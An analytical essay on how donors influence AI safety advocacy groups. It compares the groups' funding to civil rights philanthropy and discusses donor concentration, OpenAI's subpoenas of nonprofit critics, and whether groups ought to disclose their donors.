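The letters fit either account. White complained that the NAACP had already supplied the costs, so he may have been annoyed only at doing the work twice. The minutes show that the board turned its attention to the work that was funded, which would have happened whether or not its members welcomed the change. Francis makes a good case that the grant changed what the NAACP did, but a weaker one that it did so against the leaders' wishes. In both accounts, the leaders wrote their proposals to appeal to the fund, and an organisation can come to neglect one of its causes this way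 without anyone overruling it.

### Paying for the moderates

Donors can also change a movement without changing any group in it. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied this in 1986 by comparing newspaper reports of civil rights protests with grant records. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, summarises their findings. The money followed the protests. Funders favoured moderate, professionally run organisations, especially after the mid-1960s, and gave less after 1973, once the disruption had died down.

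Jenkins and Eckert called this "channelling". Suppose a movement has ten moderate organisers and ten radical ones, and a foundation pays for ten more moderates. The radicals' share falls from half to a third, even though nobody has changed their mind and no group has accepted conditions on its funding.

The effect had limits. Some funders knowingly supported militant groups, apparently to help rather than moderate them, and the money did not seem to draw the movement away from Black Power.

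The Ford Foundation is the usual example of channelling. Its largest civil rights grants in the late 1960s went to the National Urban League and the NAACP. According to Greater Diversity News' *Funding a Social Movement*, a Ford officer preferred "rational" and "constructive" programmes to "the man in the street". The Rockefeller Archive Center quotes the historian Karen Ferguson, who thinks liberal leaders wanted "to domesticate black power". Congress, by contrast, complained that Ford's grants were too political.

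Other writers are kinder to the funders. NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2014) praises a few foundations that gave the movement's leading organisations modest but useful support. The Forge, a magazine for organisers, says movement leaders eventually learned to take money while keeping their own priorities, and to walk away from funders once they were strong enough.

Funding's effect on AI safety advocacy is better described as channelling than as capture. Coefficient Giving gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan lobbying group, which was more than five times what PauseAI Global spent in three years. Funders did not have to ask PauseAI to be quieter in order for the quieter groups to become the larger part of the movement.

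### How concentrated is the money?

PauseAI publishes the names of its donors and the amounts they gave. Its largest donor in 2025 was the Future of Life Institute. The simplest measure of a group's dependence is its largest donor's share of income, since the group would lose that share if the donor left.

A fuller measure is the effective number of donors, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of each donor's share. Ten equal donors count as ten. PauseAI US got 90% of its money on Manifund from one person, so its effective number of donors there was about 1.2.

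The institute has since recommended a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US as well, so both groups now rely on it. Ordinary supporters would find it hard to replace the institute's money. PauseAI ran a Christmas appeal for €21,000, enough to pay ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026. The institute's grant to PauseAI US was roughly eight times as large.

The Future of Life Institute funds itself mostly from its reserves. In 2024 it spent about $17 million, roughly half of it on grants to other organisations, and raised only $85,000 from individual and new donors. The institute says that Vitalik Buterin, by far its largest donor, has no role in its decisions. Jaan Tallinn, one of its five board members, is the only donor with a say. But without donors to please, the board does not have to please anyone else outside the institute. If its five members lost interest in protest, both PauseAIs would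 lose a major source of money at once.

There is no sign that the institute has captured either group. PauseAI was demanding a pause before it received any of the institute's money, so it and the institute agreed from the start. The institute also funded both PauseAIs without preventing their public quarrel, which suggests it does not supervise them closely.

Research groups can be just as dependent. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every gift of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. Coefficient acknowledges that other donors could correct its blind spots, such as its slowness to expand technical safety funding. It has occasionally matched other people's gifts dollar for dollar to push grantees to find more donors.

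Coefficient Giving also advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety and offers to assemble whole portfolios of grants for them. If a group's ten donors all follow the same adviser, its funding may depend on persuading that one adviser.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

People who work at AI companies, or invested in them early, have a financial reason to oppose strict regulation. If an employee has $20 million in shares that would lose half their value under a moratorium, a donation that raised the chance of one by a hundredth of a percentage point would cost the employee $1,000 in expected share value, which is trivial compared with the donation itself. For a founder with $5 billion in shares, the same donation would cost $250,000. Self-interest is therefore a more serious worry with founders and large investors than with ordinary staff. Staff may be influenced more by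 loyalty to colleagues, or a belief that their own employer is the responsible one, than by their shares.

Several cases suggest that such donors don't always protect the industry:

- Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, but his money helped fund the Center for AI Policy, which wanted a government office with the power to block the release of new models.
- Pull the Plug has an anonymous donor who works in the industry, and its activists have heckled an Nvidia executive.
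- About 1,300 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter asking the US government to slow automated AI development.

The letter is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rule that slows every company hurts an employer much less than a rule that slows only that employer. A better test would be whether a donor kept paying for a campaign aimed at the donor's own company. Nobody seems to have documented such a case, or one in which a group dropped a demand because a donor from the industry objected.

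Some advocates suspect that funders who own AI shares, or whose friends do, avoid funding anything that might really slow AI down, so a group finds it harder to raise money as it becomes more effective. This is hard to test, because groups that ran out of money, such as the Center for AI Policy, usually had other weaknesses too.

Channelling is the more likely danger. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US says it is wrong to work for an AI company at all, so she can expect few donations from people who do. Groups that treat these employees as allies and ask for rules covering the whole industry will find it much easier to raise money from them. As AI company employees provide more of the field's funding, those groups will probably grow faster, even if every donor is sincere.

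The OpenAI Foundation raises a more direct conflict. It owns a stake in OpenAI worth about $130 billion, and according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, all but one of its board members also sit on the company's board. An advocacy group that relied on its grants would depend on the directors of a company it wanted regulated. Since it is not legally a private foundation, the OpenAI Foundation doesn't have to give away a minimum share of its assets. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports grants to 208 groups for work such as AI literacy, totaling about 0.03% of the value of that stake.

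### What sudden wealth could do

The stock market listings of the big AI companies could make many of their employees very rich. In July 2026, Anton Leicht warned that these employees' donations might do harm if they all went to the few advocacy groups already in Washington. Those groups have the staff and track records that new donors look for, and each donation improves their track records, which attracts more donations.

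Environmental philanthropy shows how long such an advantage can last. Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues found in *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* that more than half of foundation grants went to the top 20 recipients, a third of which had been leading recipients for over fifty years. Newcomers with different ideas, notably environmental justice groups, still received over 5% of grants in 2000.

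Leicht's example is the Great American AI Act, the draft that would set federal safety rules in exchange for overriding many state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan, who had presented the draft with a Republican colleague. Leicht describes one advertisement that ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. The campaign did not mention the draft's safety measures.

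He thinks the groups had made two defensible bets. They expected a better offer later, and they had allied with unions, child safety campaigners and populists who would never accept the override. He complains that no well-funded group had bet the other way, so a legislator with a new idea for a compromise had nobody to defend it and could expect hostile advertisements.

Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway, so the case is only weak evidence of harm. The case also counts against the theory that industry money makes advocates timid. Americans for Responsible Innovation has ties to the network that includes Public First Action, which Anthropic funds, yet it attacked a bill containing a concession the industry had wanted for years.

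His second fear is a backlash. Heavy, visible spending makes people suspicious and gives opponents something to organise against. He says industry spending has already led some candidates to avoid the subject of AI. He wants donors to build a wider range of groups before the money arrives, including some that can speak to each party. This would reduce the damage if one strategy failed, but donors would have to pay for some groups whose tactics they thought were wrong, and the groups would sometimes contradict each other in front of legislators.

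### How opponents use funding links

Attacks on a movement's funders are at least a century old. In 1926 a House committee warned that the Garland Fund consisted of "communists" and "pacifist plotters". Such attacks usually cite payments, which anyone can check, and claim that the donor controls the group. Supporting that claim requires evidence of what the donor asked for and what the group did in response.

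In October 2023, the news article *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) linked most of the city's new AI policy groups to effective altruism. Some of the links were financial. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) had given $2.7 million to the think tank Rethink Priorities, which funded the new Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Center for AI Safety, which had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

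Other links were personal. Eric Gastfriend, a co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had helped start an effective altruism group at Harvard, but said he was paying for the new organisation himself. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute had helped lead effective altruism's work with students but had since tried to distance himself from the movement. He said his first donors were anonymous people in technology and finance. Matsakis did not show that any funder had dictated a policy.

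The personal ties did predict later payments. Within about a year, Open Philanthropy was funding Gastfriend's group, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund later supported Colson's. Reporters were right to ask who might fund these groups next, even when they could not yet document a payment.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used the courts to ask who was funding its critics. Elon Musk, a co-founder of the company, was suing it over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. As part of that case, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

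Encode received a subpoena from OpenAI in August. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received another in his own name. A third went to the Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025) describes how Johnston learned of it one evening when his roommate texted that a man was at their door with legal papers.

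The subpoenas sought information about donors, not just a list of payments from Musk, and Johnston said his also demanded all his group's communications with journalists and lawmakers. Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit* reports that six of the seven groups had no part in the lawsuit. The seventh had only filed a brief supporting Musk's side.

OpenAI said it was looking for conflicts of interest. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the subpoenas a routine way to preserve evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The company's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the critics kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them".

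The groups denied that Musk had funded them. According to The Decoder, Calvin told a reporter that OpenAI seemed unable to believe in an organisation of people who "actually care about this". Johnston pointed out that the Midas Project had harshly criticised Musk's own AI company, calling OpenAI "saintly in comparison".

OpenAI could have pointed to an indirect connection between Musk and Encode, because Musk was an early donor to the Future of Life Institute, one of Encode's supporters. But Buterin has since given the institute far more, so Musk's donations are almost no evidence of who influenced Encode in 2025.

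The subpoenas did harm, regardless of what OpenAI intended. Johnston said in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* that insurers refused to cover the Midas Project because of the news coverage. Such demands can also take up most of a one-person group's time, while a large organisation can pass them to its lawyers. But the subpoenas also brought the groups sympathetic publicity, and some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic.

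### The accusations of autumn 2026

After the summer's alarm over AI, The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. It listed several real payments. Encode, which gave organisational support to the employees' letter, has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, has received money from Coefficient.

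The article also reported signs of planning in Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before Coxon's first post on X, which came from an account less than a week old. Calvin was among the first to repost Coxon's message. Coxon evidently prepared the announcement with a journalist, and some advocates may have known about it in advance. People usually release important news this way, and none of this shows that a donor arranged the announcement.

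Much of the remaining evidence is weaker still. The article counts marriages, former relationships and old accounts on an effective altruism forum as links. It says Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, although he is one of five board members. It treats one person's gift to a super PAC in the Public First network as a tie to Anthropic, although Anthropic had forbidden that network to spend the company's money on elections. And the alarm began with a failure in OpenAI's own testing, which OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed themselves.

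The article includes no replies from the groups it names. Their best defence is that shared funders are normal in a small field. If one donor supports 80% of the groups in a field, two groups picked at random will share that donor 64% of the time, even if they have never spoken to each other. Evidence of control would have to be more specific, such as a grant agreement that set a campaign's timing, or a group that changed its position after a call from its funder.

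### Comparing the safeguards

**Many small donors** give a movement the best protection against the influence of any single donor. Replacing the institute's $200,000 grant to PauseAI US would take about 830 people giving $20 a month for a year. PauseAI's French chapter has more than a hundred paying members, so that target is ambitious but not absurd for a national group. Small gifts can also get a group started. According to *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, gifts of about $400 to $10,000 let Elmore leave her job before the organisation existed.

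Small donors also influence the groups they fund. They respond to dramatic appeals, and Elmore has said that public condemnation of AI companies brings in donations. Having members also doesn't protect a group's independence if their dues cannot pay for what it wants to do. The NAACP raised most of its money from members but still could not afford to turn down the Garland Fund.

**Unrestricted grants that last several years** remove most of a funder's leverage until renewal. Du Bois preferred block grants that a Black organisation could spend as it chose, and distrusted grants that required cooperation with a white board. A promise not to interfere is less reliable than money already handed over. Garland told his directors in 1922 not to control the groups they funded, and seven years later they were designing the groups' projects. Buterin's gift left the Future of Life Institute free because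 he gave it all without conditions. But a funder who has handed over three years' money can do little if the leader turns out to be reckless.

A policy of refusing company money is easy to explain to the public. The Future of Life Institute takes nothing from Big Tech or from companies trying to build AI as capable as people, which it can afford to do because of its reserves. The rule doesn't apply to people who own shares in those companies, so the institute can still take money from Tallinn. A group that also refused money from everyone who works at an AI company would be more independent, but in most cases it would have much less money.

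**Published donor lists** let volunteers, journalists and legislators see a movement's dependence on its donors, but they don't reduce it. Publishing the lists is also the only one of these safeguards that can hurt the donors.

### Should groups name their donors?

Donors take a risk when their names become public. An employee who funds a campaign for strict regulation may fear losing their job, and a donor who also supports candidates may become a target for the industry's super PACs. Members of the civil rights movement faced more violent retaliation. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership list, partly because members whose names had been revealed earlier had lost jobs and received threats.

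Secrecy gives opponents an easy argument, though. O'Leary's question about who was really funding OpenAI's critics would have had much less force against a group with a public list of funders. Publishing the list does provide material for articles like The Stanford Review's, but readers can check the payments those articles report and judge the rest for themselves. A promise of secrecy also may not hold, because a group can be subpoenaed for names it has never published.

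PauseAI UK says that a large part of the money available to it comes only on condition of public anonymity. As a compromise, it asks anyone who gives more than £10,000 where the money comes from, whether they are acting for someone else, and what major financial interests they have in AI. Its board then decides whether to accept the gift. Influential donor advisers go through similar checks. The director is the only board member the group has ever paid.

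This protects the group against an investor who wants it to attack a competitor, but the public has to trust the board. The public would need less trust if the group published each large donor's line of work and share of the group's income, without the donor's name. If volunteers knew that an employee of an AI company supplied 40% of the budget, they could watch for signs that the group was going easy on that company.

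The case for publishing a donor's name is stronger the more influence that donor could have. Someone who gives 1% of a group's budget cannot realistically steer it, so the group gains little by naming them. A donor who supplies a third of the budget could close the group by leaving, and the volunteers who march for it have a strong claim to know who that donor is. A threshold based on a share of income would cover such donors in groups of any size. Epoch's $70,000 threshold works for an organisation with tens of millions of dollars, but at PauseAI UK it could hide the people who pay for most of the group's work.
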